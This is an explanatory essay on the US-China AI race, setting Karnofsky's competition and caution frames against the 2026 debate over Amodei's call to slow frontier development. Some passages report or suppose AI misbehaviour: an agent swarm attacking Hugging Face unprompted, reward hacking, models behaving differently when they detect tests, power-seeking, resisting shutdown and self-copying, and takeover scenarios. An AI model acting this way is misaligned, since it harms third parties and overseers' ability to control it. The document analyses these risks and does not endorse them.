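# AI rivalry and international cooperation: why a policy that helps under one view can do harm under the other

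## What are the competition and caution frames, and where do they conflict?

Companies in the United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and people who study that rivalry disagree about its main danger. Those who take the competition frame care most about which country or company leads in advanced AI. They tend to support speed and pressure on rival states. In the caution frame, the priority is that no one builds the technology hastily or recklessly, so people who hold this view tend to support a slower pace and cooperation between states.

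The disagreement reached the White House in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay asking his own industry to slow down. He wanted companies to continue improving their frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), but slowly enough for safety work to keep up.

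One of Amodei's two reasons was recursive self-improvement, which means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. In a later passage, which Lifland (2026) quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Amodei described a range of such work. At one end is using AI to write code for filtering data, which companies have done for years. At the other is a model building its successor with no human intervention or understanding, which he said AI cannot yet do. His second reason was an incident at OpenAI, a rival company, in the summer of 2026. During a test, a swarm of its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code, without being asked to. This was a case of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Amodei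 granted that the incident hurt no one and did little damage, but he worried about the same behaviour in a more capable swarm.

Several of Amodei's competitors backed him. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported his call (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*), and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement. President Trump responded, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China" (Axadle, *US Politicians Back AI Development Despite Industry Warnings*). Representative Ro Khanna, however, thought Amodei's plan was too weak and wanted a ban on self-improving AI (The Tribune, 2026, *It doesn't go nearly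 far enough*).

### Karnofsky's two frames

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, named the two frames in *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021), an essay on his blog Cold Takes. The essay assumes that AI able to automate scientific and technological progress could well arrive this century and set off an explosion of further inventions. Karnofsky argues that what people should do about it now depends heavily on which of two things they worry about.

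For the caution frame, Karnofsky ranked four ways the transition could go. The worst is misaligned AI, in which systems with objectives of their own spread and push humanity aside or wipe it out. The next worst is what he called adversarial technological maturity. AI systems do what their owners want, but the owners are rival countries or coalitions, each under intense pressure to expand as fast as it can before the others do. Karnofsky thought this could lead to war, or to one totalitarian regime entrenching itself permanently. The second best is negotiation and governance, in which countries foresee this rivalry and agree on limits beforehand. The best is reflection, in which the world coordinates well enough to put off every irreversible step while people decide together what future they want. He allowed for exceptions to this order, since adversarial technological maturity could be worse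 than misaligned AI if it gave power to people who deliberately inflict suffering.

On this ranking, rushing makes the bad outcomes more likely and trust makes the good ones possible, and the actions he listed follow from that. One was to build trust between the major powers, perhaps through an AI version of Pugwash, the international conference that tries to reduce the risk of military conflict. Others were to oppose hawkish foreign policy, discourage governments and investors from putting large sums into AI research, and encourage AI companies to think through the implications of their research before publishing it or scaling it up.

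The competition frame focuses on which country and company develop the decisive technology first, because that country's government and that company's leaders could make many of the crucial decisions about what happens next. It therefore matters a great deal whether the government is authoritarian, whether its leaders understand the stakes, and whether they would use the technology to secure one group's dominance. Karnofsky could not name any government he felt great about on that last point. People who think they know whom to back will want more AI investment in less authoritarian countries and faster progress at companies whose leaders seem wise.

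The competition frame and adversarial technological maturity both involve rivals, but the first is a strategy for the years before advanced AI exists, while the second is a condition the world might fall into afterwards. Karnofsky noted in the Cold Takes essay that a government might compete hard, develop advanced AI long before anyone else, and then use its position to prevent that condition. Failing at competition might also make the condition more likely. So accepting the caution frame's whole ranking of outcomes can still give someone a reason to want a particular country ahead.

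Still, the two frames mostly lead to opposite practical advice. Suppose a government is deciding whether to subsidise its leading AI company to speed it up. In the competition frame, the subsidy raises the chance that a decent government makes the important decisions. In the caution frame, it cuts the time available for safety research and gives every rival a reason to hurry too. Karnofsky observed that actions that look important in one frame "often look actively harmful" in the other, which is a stronger claim than that the two camps have different priorities.

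He thought the weight each frame deserves depends largely on how hard it is to build AI systems that do not end up with harmful aims of their own. If it is very hard, rushing makes the worst outcome more likely, and it hardly matters who wins. If it is easy, who wins matters most, because the winner will probably get what it wants from the technology. He pointed to an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some respondents put the chance that such problems would drastically reduce the value of the future below 5%, others put it above 95%, and the rest fell just about everywhere in between. A survey of one small community cannot settle how large the risk is, but it does show that in 2021 even specialists disagreed about it, and so about whether speed helps or harms.

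Karnofsky expected the competition frame to attract more support than it deserves. He wrote that helping good people beat bad people is a more stirring cause than avoiding a disaster caused by sloppy design, and that people tend to be overconfident about who the good ones are. Speeding up a favoured company or country is also usually more lucrative and exciting than restraint. And people can picture falling behind a frightening rival more easily than they can picture misaligned AI, which sounds like science fiction.

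He offered these as judgements about psychology, without supporting data. They address why people might adopt the competition frame, not whether it is correct. The events of 2026 partly fit his expectation. Trump and Johnson immediately invoked the rivalry with China, but some of the loudest calls for restraint came from executives whose companies profit from speed, which he had not led readers to expect.

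Two essays from the same week of September illustrate his point about overconfidence fairly well. Amodei warned in his that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. A day later Chen Yixin, head of China's Ministry of State Security, published an essay about AI in the hands of "hostile forces", and accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back other countries. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) covers both. Each side can use the competition frame to justify trying to get ahead of the other.

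Karnofsky put "serious weight on both frames", said he was quite uncertain which was more useful, and called the division a simplification. One of his examples combines the two frames. A person might fear haste above all and still want one country to hurry now, so that it gains a clear enough lead to take its time later. He also thought some work was worth doing under either frame, including technical research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as intended) and efforts to give governments better values and more thoughtful decision-makers.

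### Pace and foreign relations are separate choices

Karnofsky's sketch pairs fast AI development with adversarial foreign relations, and slow development with friendlier ones. The pairing is common but not necessary, because how fast to build AI and how to treat a rival state are separate decisions. In 2026, people defended all four combinations.

Much of the hostility between the United States and China concerns compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Compute comes from advanced chips, and the United States tries to keep the best of them from China through export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking tools or access to them abroad. The two countries also quarrel over distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The practice is fairly common in the industry, as *Dario Amodei Says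 He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) explained. The American complaint is that Chinese companies do it on an industrial scale and against the rules of the companies whose models they copy. The two quarrels are connected because distillation takes much less compute than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese companies build better models than their supply of chips would normally allow. Amodei made that argument in a July 2026 letter, as *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026) reported.

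The Trump administration's AI policy is an example of a fast and hostile approach. Its 2025 AI Action Plan aimed to speed up innovation and reduce federal scrutiny, and in July 2026 the administration was threatening Chinese AI companies with sanctions over distillation. That September, the FBI and two other federal agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract American models' capabilities. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless.

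Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, is closer to fast and cooperative. Garekar described him as dismissing the risks of AI as overblown, and The News' *Anthropic CEO urges US to block AI chip sales to China* reported that he wanted the restrictions on chip sales eased. This is cooperation in the sense of trade, with Nvidia as the seller. The Trump administration provides a diplomatic example. In the same month that Trump rejected a slowdown, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move that Amodei (2026) applauded in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The four combinations therefore classify policies better than people, since one government can pursue a fast and hostile policy and a fast and cooperative one within weeks of each other.

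Amodei is an example of the slow and hostile position, though he does not fit it perfectly. In the essay where he called for a slower pace, he also urged Washington to sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China, as *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports. He told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China", and *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) criticises him for saying so. These positions are compatible because he wanted a slowdown only if it did not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, and fewer chips in China make overtaking harder.

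But Amodei also wanted talks with Beijing, and wrote that pacing on a global scale would need China's cooperation. That puts the two halves of the plan in tension. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Speaking to KPBS, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation would consist of if the United States wants China's help on safety while restricting its access to compute.

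Some people advocate a slow and cooperative approach. In The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, called for an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would fall back on a slow and hostile approach only if that failed and China's leaders seemed set on racing regardless. The United States would then build as slowly as it could without losing, while acting to slow China down.

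Lifland and Amodei both think rushing AI development is dangerous, but they disagree about how much time safety requires. Lifland believes getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China would last, so an international deal is probably necessary. He interprets Amodei as thinking a slowdown within the US may be enough.

### Rivalry between companies and rivalry between states

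People also use the word "race" for two different contests, one among companies for customers, investors and staff, and one among states for security and influence. Karnofsky's competition frame covers both, since he asked which countries and which organisations would lead, but the two contests need different remedies.

Amodei argues that commercial incentives can drive companies into a "race to the bottom" on safety. He hopes to counter it with a "race to the top", in which a company's good practices help it recruit and competitors then copy them. If that is too weak, a government can impose the same rules on every company under its jurisdiction. It may have to impose them, because some agreements among competitors to slow down would be legally difficult without government support. No authority above the United States and China can impose rules on both, so an agreement between them would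 depend on verification, meaning ways for each to check that the other is keeping it.

A company's interests can also conflict with its government's aims. Nvidia, for example, would gain from selling China chips that Washington's China hawks want to keep in the US. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also suspected that the call for a slowdown was self-interested. He said it smacked of "regulatory capture", rules that protect established companies from newer ones, and that any company frightened by its own models could slow down without anyone's permission.

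The rivalry between states and the rivalry between companies affect each other. Johnson used the first as a reason to leave the second alone, arguing that a rule that slowed every American company equally would put none of them behind another but could put all of them behind China. The dispute over distillation began as a complaint by Anthropic and others about Chinese competitors, but by September 2026 federal security agencies and a Chinese ministry were trading statements about it.

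In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview, Karnofsky argued that too many of the competing AI companies do not believe in the risks, or do not care, and simply want to win. He has come to reject the common description of the race as a trap in which everyone would like to slow down but nobody dares to go first. He thought these competitors would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, so one careful company stepping back would achieve little. He saw no way to reach a really low level of risk without government rules that bind everyone. Karnofsky was working at Anthropic by then, and his wife is a co-founder and president of the company, so he has a large financial stake in its success.

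The argument is convenient for someone in his position, and the events of September 2026 are some evidence against it. Altman, Hassabis, Musk and Nadella all spoke in favour of a slower pace within days of Amodei's essay, roughly as one would expect if they had been in the trap all along. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta fits Karnofsky's account better. He opposed an industry-wide slowdown, arguing that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a product over safety concerns without demanding that its rivals do the same.

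## Why do competition-minded analysts favour speed and pressure on rivals?

Competition-minded analysts usually argue that advanced AI gives its owner large military and economic advantages, and that an early lead lasts or even grows. They add that the leading country shapes the rules for everyone else, and that an authoritarian country would use that position for surveillance, repression and coercion. They conclude that a democracy that holds back takes a serious risk, however good its reasons. The conclusion depends on most of these claims being true, so a weakness in one can seriously undermine it.

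The Trump administration made its case in the White House's *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Trump's foreword called achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published on his site For Our Posterity in June 2024, had made a similar case at much greater length. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on how to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, until the company fired him in April 2024 after he raised security concerns. He now runs an AI investment fund of over $1.5 billion, according to a course page at Aalborg University, so he has a financial stake in how the technology develops. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* differs from both because it argues for staying ahead of China while also asking companies to slow down.

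A day after Amodei's essay appeared, Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, asked in *The Race to What?* (2026) what a country would lead in, by how much, for how long, and how the lead would become domination. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and that it needs to be able to defend itself. But he thinks Amodei asserted the rest of the argument more than demonstrated it.

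### From better models to military power

The White House opened the plan by declaring that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, as quoted in Asia Times. The quoted passage doesn't explain how this would happen, but Aschenbrenner did. He expected superintelligence to automate research, compress a century of discoveries into a decade, and set off a boom in robotics. On this view, even a few months' lead could bring an overwhelming military advantage, according to AI Law Wiki's summary of *Situational Awareness*. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with better technology quickly defeated a large Iraqi army. Amodei, whose example is narrower, thinks China could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies militarily.

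Bauschard replies that different countries could lead in different areas of AI, including benchmark scores, cyber offence, cyber defence, robotics, manufacturing and everyday use. A country with a high benchmark score still has to source minerals, build factories and train engineers before it can get drones to the battlefield. He argues that the gaps that matter are specific ones that change what one side can do to the other.

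The White House's own plan partly supports him. AGORA's copy of the *2025 AI Action Plan* says that the bottleneck is not necessarily the availability of models but slow adoption, especially in large organisations. The White House also took two steps that would be unnecessary if having the best model were enough. It told officials to look for supply-chain problems facing American drone and robot makers, and it asked the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to keep comparing AI adoption by American and rival security services.

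The best reply to Bauschard is that cyberattacks don't need drone factories. He grants that China would have a serious advantage if its AI could attack American weapons and infrastructure while American systems could not detect, counter or recover from the attacks. The evidence from current models is also strongest for cyberattacks. Mint's *Anthropic vs. China* described the latest American models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, as uncannily good at finding unsuspected weaknesses in all major software, and said China and criminal hackers were at most a year behind.

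The same columnist suggested that mutual vulnerability might deter both sides. China relies on software for almost every payment and for monitoring its citizens, so a cyberattack could shut down its economy as thoroughly as America's. But he also wondered whether Beijing might pass such tools to anti-Western hackers and deny it, which would weaken deterrence because the victim could not tell whom to punish.

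Another possible reply, based on Aschenbrenner's mechanism, is that sufficiently capable AI would also speed up factories and robotics, easing Bauschard's bottlenecks. That might happen, but it is a forecast about systems that do not yet exist. Bauschard responds that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh everything else that makes a country strong, it is not obvious that the United States would still control it.

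The history of nuclear weapons gives some reason to doubt that a technological lead will be decisive. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the American nuclear lead over the Soviet Union was short-lived and was followed by decades of stalemate, and that nuclear energy did little for either economy. CNAS still wants the United States to seek decisive superiority in AI. One reason it gives is that AI can be useful in all kinds of military work, from logistics to autonomous weapons, whereas nuclear weapons are mostly for deterrence. That distinction is fair, but it makes a broad advantage more plausible than a decisive one.

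### Whether a lead lasts

If AI progress continued at its old pace, a lead of a few months would not be worth much. As Bauschard puts it, one company might release the best model in September and a rival a better one in October. The case for competing is much stronger if leads compound. The usual reason to expect that is recursive self-improvement, in which the country with better AI uses it to build the next generation faster and so extends its lead.

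If AI compressed a century of discoveries into a decade, to use Aschenbrenner's figures, a six-month lead would equal about five years of progress at the old rate. A rival that reached the same stage would get the same speed-up, but only after the leader had had six months to use its advantage.

So far, the evidence on countries mostly suggests the opposite. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites a Stanford report that put the overall performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent and said that the two countries' models had traded places at the top of various rankings since early 2025. JPMorgan analysts judged that Chinese models released in the summer of 2026 were close to the American frontier, though the United States still led in capability. Qi writes for the state-run Global Times, which has reason to choose numbers that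 flatter China, but both assessments come from American institutions.

A small gap on benchmarks can coincide with a larger gap in practice, since scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test. Alberto thinks, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, that two American companies dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind to threaten the West's position. The disagreement illustrates Bauschard's point that people need to say what the lead is in.

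Someone who expects leads to compound can also answer that past experience is weak evidence, because AI did little AI research until recently. Amodei dates a drastic acceleration to about the summer of 2026. If he is right, China narrowed the gap under different conditions. That reply is reasonable, but it means that the strongest form of the claim has no track record, since no country has yet turned a small AI lead into a permanent one.

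Speed and pressure go together because a leader can widen the gap either by moving faster or by making it harder for others to follow. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies already have a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid squandering it. Aschenbrenner, who worried about theft, wrote that American labs were handing the key secrets of advanced AI to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) "on a silver platter", and he wanted far stronger security. Pressure of this sort makes more sense the more a rival's progress depends on American chips and models rather than on its own engineers.

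Governments have not acted as though a permanent lead were at stake. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay against later events and found it more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Aschenbrenner had expected a tough security response, but commercial deals and looser export controls followed instead. Competition-minded analysts could say governments were careless, but officials may have doubted the argument or cared more about sales.

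### Who writes the rules

The White House expects leadership in AI to bring influence over the rules. In the plan, it argued that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, could become global standards in parts of business and academic research. It therefore wanted leading open models "founded on American values", and it told a federal testing centre to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. Anthropic similarly argued that countries leading in AI can shape the norms that govern it.

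This argument has some merit, because a business that builds its products on one country's model takes on that model's tendencies, and switching is inconvenient. But the mechanism depends on wide use, which doesn't require the most capable system. JPMorgan's analysts described China as competing aggressively on cost, openness and distribution, and the models they named are free to download. A country could be months ahead in capability while much of the world builds on its rival's software.

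CNAS found a similar problem in diplomacy, where many developing countries were sceptical of American warnings about existential risk, partly because they feared that strict safety rules would keep them from using AI to grow their economies. China encouraged that suspicion. CNAS concluded that the United States should talk less about danger and more about benefits. Because CNAS considers China's safety culture deficient, it also concluded that spreading American AI might do more for safety than limited agreements with Beijing. The claim that countries that lead in AI shape the rules is therefore plausible, but it supports exports and adoption at least as much as racing to build a stronger model.

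### What an authoritarian leader would do

The claim about authoritarian control has good evidence behind it, at least for what happens inside China. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei describes how AI could help an autocracy hold on to power. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns Superintelligent AI Could Fuel a 'Totalitarian Nightmare'* quotes him writing that China has "hands down the clearest path" to a totalitarian nightmare, and he points to the AI surveillance it already uses to repress the Uyghurs. He imagines a government with AI equal to tens of millions of highly skilled people, which could read the world's electronic communications, spot dissent before it forms and suppress it, and tailor propaganda more precisely than any human operation has.

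Amodei also argued that repression with AI requires far fewer people than traditional repression. That may be the most important part of his argument, because soldiers and police sometimes refuse orders, and a regime that did not need them would be harder to bring down. CNAS adds that China exports its surveillance technology through the Digital Silk Road, its programme of digital projects abroad. It also says that American companies often accommodate such systems and sometimes actively support them.

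But surveillance at home does not require a lead over the United States. China built its system in Xinjiang while it was behind in AI. An argument about who wins the race has to rest on coercion abroad, for which the evidence is much weaker. Bauschard, borrowing a term from competitive debating, calls Amodei's reasoning an "incomplete link chain". Amodei concludes that China could dominate democracies because it is authoritarian and might lead in AI, but he leaves open how large a lead this would take and how China would turn it into control over other countries.

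A defender of Amodei could reply that a country does not need to be sure a rival would use overwhelming power before trying to avoid being at its mercy. A decent chance of coercion is reason enough, because the harm would be enormous. It is reasonable to insure against such a risk, but any country can apply the same principle to any other, including China to the United States.

Bauschard also objects that Amodei treats AI as something that might escape human control when he discusses safety, but as an obedient tool of governments when he discusses China. This is a little unfair, because Amodei considered both cases in the passage Bauschard quotes. He wrote that projects linked to the CCP would run the risk of misalignment, and that "even if they avoid those risks" they could dominate democracies.

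That passage is weaker in its contrast with American companies, which Amodei said are "carefully preventing" the same risks. Elsewhere in the essay, he wrote that similar but less severe incidents than the Hugging Face attack had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If American companies cannot reliably control their systems either, an American lead protects people from Chinese coercion but does less to protect them from AI itself.

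He also does not think democratic governments are inherently safe. He wanted them to treat mass AI surveillance and AI propaganda as red lines, no matter who crosses them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his central demand is that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them resemble their adversaries. His case for a democratic lead therefore depends on how democracies use it, whereas Trump's foreword treats dominance itself as the goal.

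### Why restraint and cooperation look dangerous

If all of this is right, restraint by one side moves the advantage to the other. Amodei wrote that declining to build AI either deprives people of its benefits or "places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The White House applied the same idea to domestic rules, arguing that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage".

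Amodei and Aschenbrenner also have a safety argument for being ahead, which differs sharply from the White House's argument. Aschenbrenner thought that a healthy lead would be decisive for safety. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that if the two countries are neck and neck, it will be rational for both to keep pushing, because the economic and military value is so great that only very strong evidence of danger would stop them. A country with a comfortable lead has room to pause. This only works if the leader uses its lead to be cautious. A government that always wants to extend its lead will never find a good time to slow down, and neither Trump's foreword nor CNAS's call to extend the lead "to the greatest extent possible" suggests when to do so.

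The White House plan did include some safety work, such as research on how models work internally and how to keep them under control, because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. So even someone who cares only about winning has reason to want reliable AI, although wanting it is a much smaller commitment than slowing down to get it.

Competition-minded analysts see several risks in cooperating with a rival. Talks about safety could reveal how a company trains or protects its models, and analysts who already believe that labs leak secrets will not want to open another channel. An agreement might also bind only the side that keeps its word. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that satellites could count the missiles limited by Cold War treaties, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions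 about recipes. A pause also gives the trailing side time to catch up, a worry that Leavy (2026) expresses in the headline *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

These concerns are legitimate, but they apply to some kinds of cooperation much more than others. A promise to halt secret training runs is hard to check, and keeping it puts a country at a disadvantage if the other side cheats. Warning each other about a dangerous incident reveals far less and does not require anyone to slow down. In April 2025 CNAS, which is pessimistic about Beijing, judged the potential for cooperation to be negligible on state surveillance, low on military norms and medium-low on catastrophic risks. It still recommended diplomacy on AI in nuclear command and, more discreetly, on AI safety. Its broader view was that the race was already under way and that there was no better feasible alternative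 to winning it.

### How the race looks from China

Chinese commentators make much the same argument about America. They see American controls as an attempt to keep their country down, and conclude that the danger lies in falling behind. Alberto reports that the Global Times accused Amodei of wanting to preserve an American monopoly and "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Experts interviewed by Qi thought that the executives calling for a slowdown and the officials rejecting one wanted the same thing. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that companies ahead in a race want everyone else to slow down "while they keep running". Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, thought that Americans assume other countries would treat them as they would treat others.

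Chinese officials also describe American AI as a weapon. TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"* reports that Chen Yixin, the state security minister, named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of new cybersecurity threats in his September essay. He also accused hostile forces of using AI in a propaganda war that endangers China's political system. His fears are quite similar to Amodei's, although by security he largely means the security of Communist Party rule.

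State newspapers and ministers have obvious reasons to talk like this. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a more personal account, a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. He expects AI to match his own skills within six months to a year, and he keeps building it because other companies would do so without him. He does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI openly and cheaply, and he especially does not want Anthropic to control it. The post went viral, but it cannot show what most Chinese researchers think. It does suggest that such views do not come only from the official line.

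Each version of the argument is stronger than the other on some points. The evidence of mass repression in Xinjiang has no equivalent in the Chinese case against the United States. But the Chinese claim of containment requires little inference, because the American president has put his name to a demand for unchallenged dominance and Washington restricts the chips that China can buy. The Asia Society's Lizzi C. Lee, quoted in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, said that each country wants to prevent the other from establishing a technological "chokepoint" over it.

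Speed and pressure on rivals create what scholars of international relations call a security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another and provoke a response. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring it. Bauschard gives a specific version, citing a March 2025 report by FP Analytics. The report warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AI as capable as people, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became lasting. On that account, a bigger American lead could make war more likely.

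Amodei has proposed one way to make a large lead less threatening. In a plan quoted in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a coalition of democracies would use AI to build military superiority and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Its adversaries would eventually do better to give up competing than to fight a stronger opponent. The plan does offer China something, but China would have to accept military inferiority first and trust the coalition to deliver the benefits afterwards. Its leaders have little reason to agree if they believe they can catch up.

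## Why do safety-minded analysts favour caution and cooperation?

Safety-minded analysts think a country could reach superintelligence first and still be worse off than if nobody had. No one can yet guarantee control of AI systems much more capable than people. A race leaves less time to work out how to control them, and draws researchers and compute away from the problem. If such a system escaped control, it could harm every country, including the one that built it.

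People can accept this argument even if they distrust the Chinese government. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) grants, for the sake of argument, most of what competition-minded analysts believe, including that whoever controls artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work) could dominate everyone else. It still argues that racing is a mistake, even for a country that cares only about itself.

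### Why control is in doubt

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, trace the problem partly to how developers train AI. One central method, reinforcement learning, uses a reward that only approximates what trainers want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Trainers can also see what a system does much more clearly than why it does it. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training but quite different behaviour afterwards. Tests are of limited help because frontier models can frequently detect them and sometimes act differently when they do.

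A system with the wrong goals could be dangerous without being hostile. Power, resources and survival are useful for almost any goal, so a superintelligent system might seek all three and resist being switched off. Rendall and his co-authors think it could easily copy itself across the internet, or talk people into leaving it running.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. The Hugging Face attack, one of two incidents cited, suggests that today's systems will knowingly break rules to earn a reward. But nobody has observed a superintelligent system, so the claim that one would go further and seize power is a prediction. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, while most thought it less likely.

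That is still a lot of doubt about something that could end in human extinction. But competition-minded analysts reason in much the same way about Chinese coercion, so the possibility of disaster can't settle the question by itself. The answer depends on how much racing raises the risk of extinction and how much it lowers the risk of coercion.

### What a race does to safety work

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a reason to expect racing to raise the risk of losing control of AI. If a race doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models and use it in safety work before the next one arrives. By the time AI reaches any given level of capability, they will have learned less about how to control it. Competition also gives developers a reason to put their staff and AI systems to work on capabilities rather than safety.

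The doubling is only an assumption, and a race might attract enough money to pay for many more safety researchers, which would make up for some of the lost time. But more researchers wouldn't help with the second problem the two authors raise, which is that a race makes safety research less useful. Borrowing a simple model from Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk, they compare how capable a developer's best AI is with how capable an AI the developer could handle safely. Development is safe as long as the first level stays below the second. Much safety research consists of tests that warn a developer when it is about to exceed the safe level, and a warning is of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop.

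Solving alignment would also leave other dangers in place. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, by which they mean at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

- Misaligned AI could take over.
- People who control obedient AI could use it to dominate everyone else.
- A country could start a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- Rapid changes could disrupt one part of society after another until the whole thing collapsed.
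- Competition could push people to hand over more and more decisions to AI until they had lost control.

Alignment research by itself addresses only the first. The others depend at least partly on laws, treaties and institutions, which require time and open debate. A race leaves less time and gives developers a reason to keep secrets.

### Three risks: being overtaken, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues group the dangers of a race between the United States and China into three. One is that a rival overtakes the country that chose to race. At most one side can win, and it may not be the United States. Spies might also steal enough to wipe out a lead. The danger of being overtaken is the least developed of the three, and it can also be used to argue for racing, because competition-minded analysts would say that staying out of a race is the surest way to lose it. Rendall and colleagues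 respond that China doesn't yet appear to be racing, so the United States could provoke a contest that it then loses.

The second risk the paper describes is war. Military AI leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and might tempt a country that is falling behind to let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that choice. AI is also harder to count than missiles or planes, so two governments could each believe they would win a war. And if one government feared that its rival's AI could soon find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, it might attack while it still could.

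The three authors don't treat such an attack as likely. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. But the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make a government quicker to fire.

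The third risk, loss of control, is the only new one, because earlier arms races didn't involve weapons with goals of their own. A race takes time and money from safety research, makes it harder for American and Chinese scientists to work together, and tempts developers to loosen restraints. Even if most developers are cautious, the least careful one could determine the outcome for everyone.

### The Manhattan Trap

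In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) go further and argue that the beliefs behind a race to superintelligence make the race self-defeating. The title refers to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a similar programme for AGI.

Katzke and Futerman identify two beliefs that someone must hold to favour such a race. The first is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed rival. The second is that governments understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either belief, but they ask what would follow if both were true and find three dangers.

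The first reason is the risk of war. A government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have good reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike. The United States could avoid an attack if its rivals didn't realise what was at stake, but then it would have no need to race. It could also try to hide the project, but that is unlikely to work with something so large. Or its rivals might hold back because they thought they could still win, but that requires a close race, in which the United States would not have the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wanted to use to work on safety.

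A similar argument applies to loss of control. AI that could defeat every army would be a disaster if it escaped. It would also have to beat other countries' nearly equal AI, which suggests that capabilities would have to jump very quickly. Control methods might then fail, and researchers would have very little time to develop new ones. Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control is more likely if the advantage is decisive than if it isn't, but they don't say how likely it is.

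The last danger is a coup. Such a system would make one much easier, because the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. A country racing to protect democracy from China could lose its own democracy this way.

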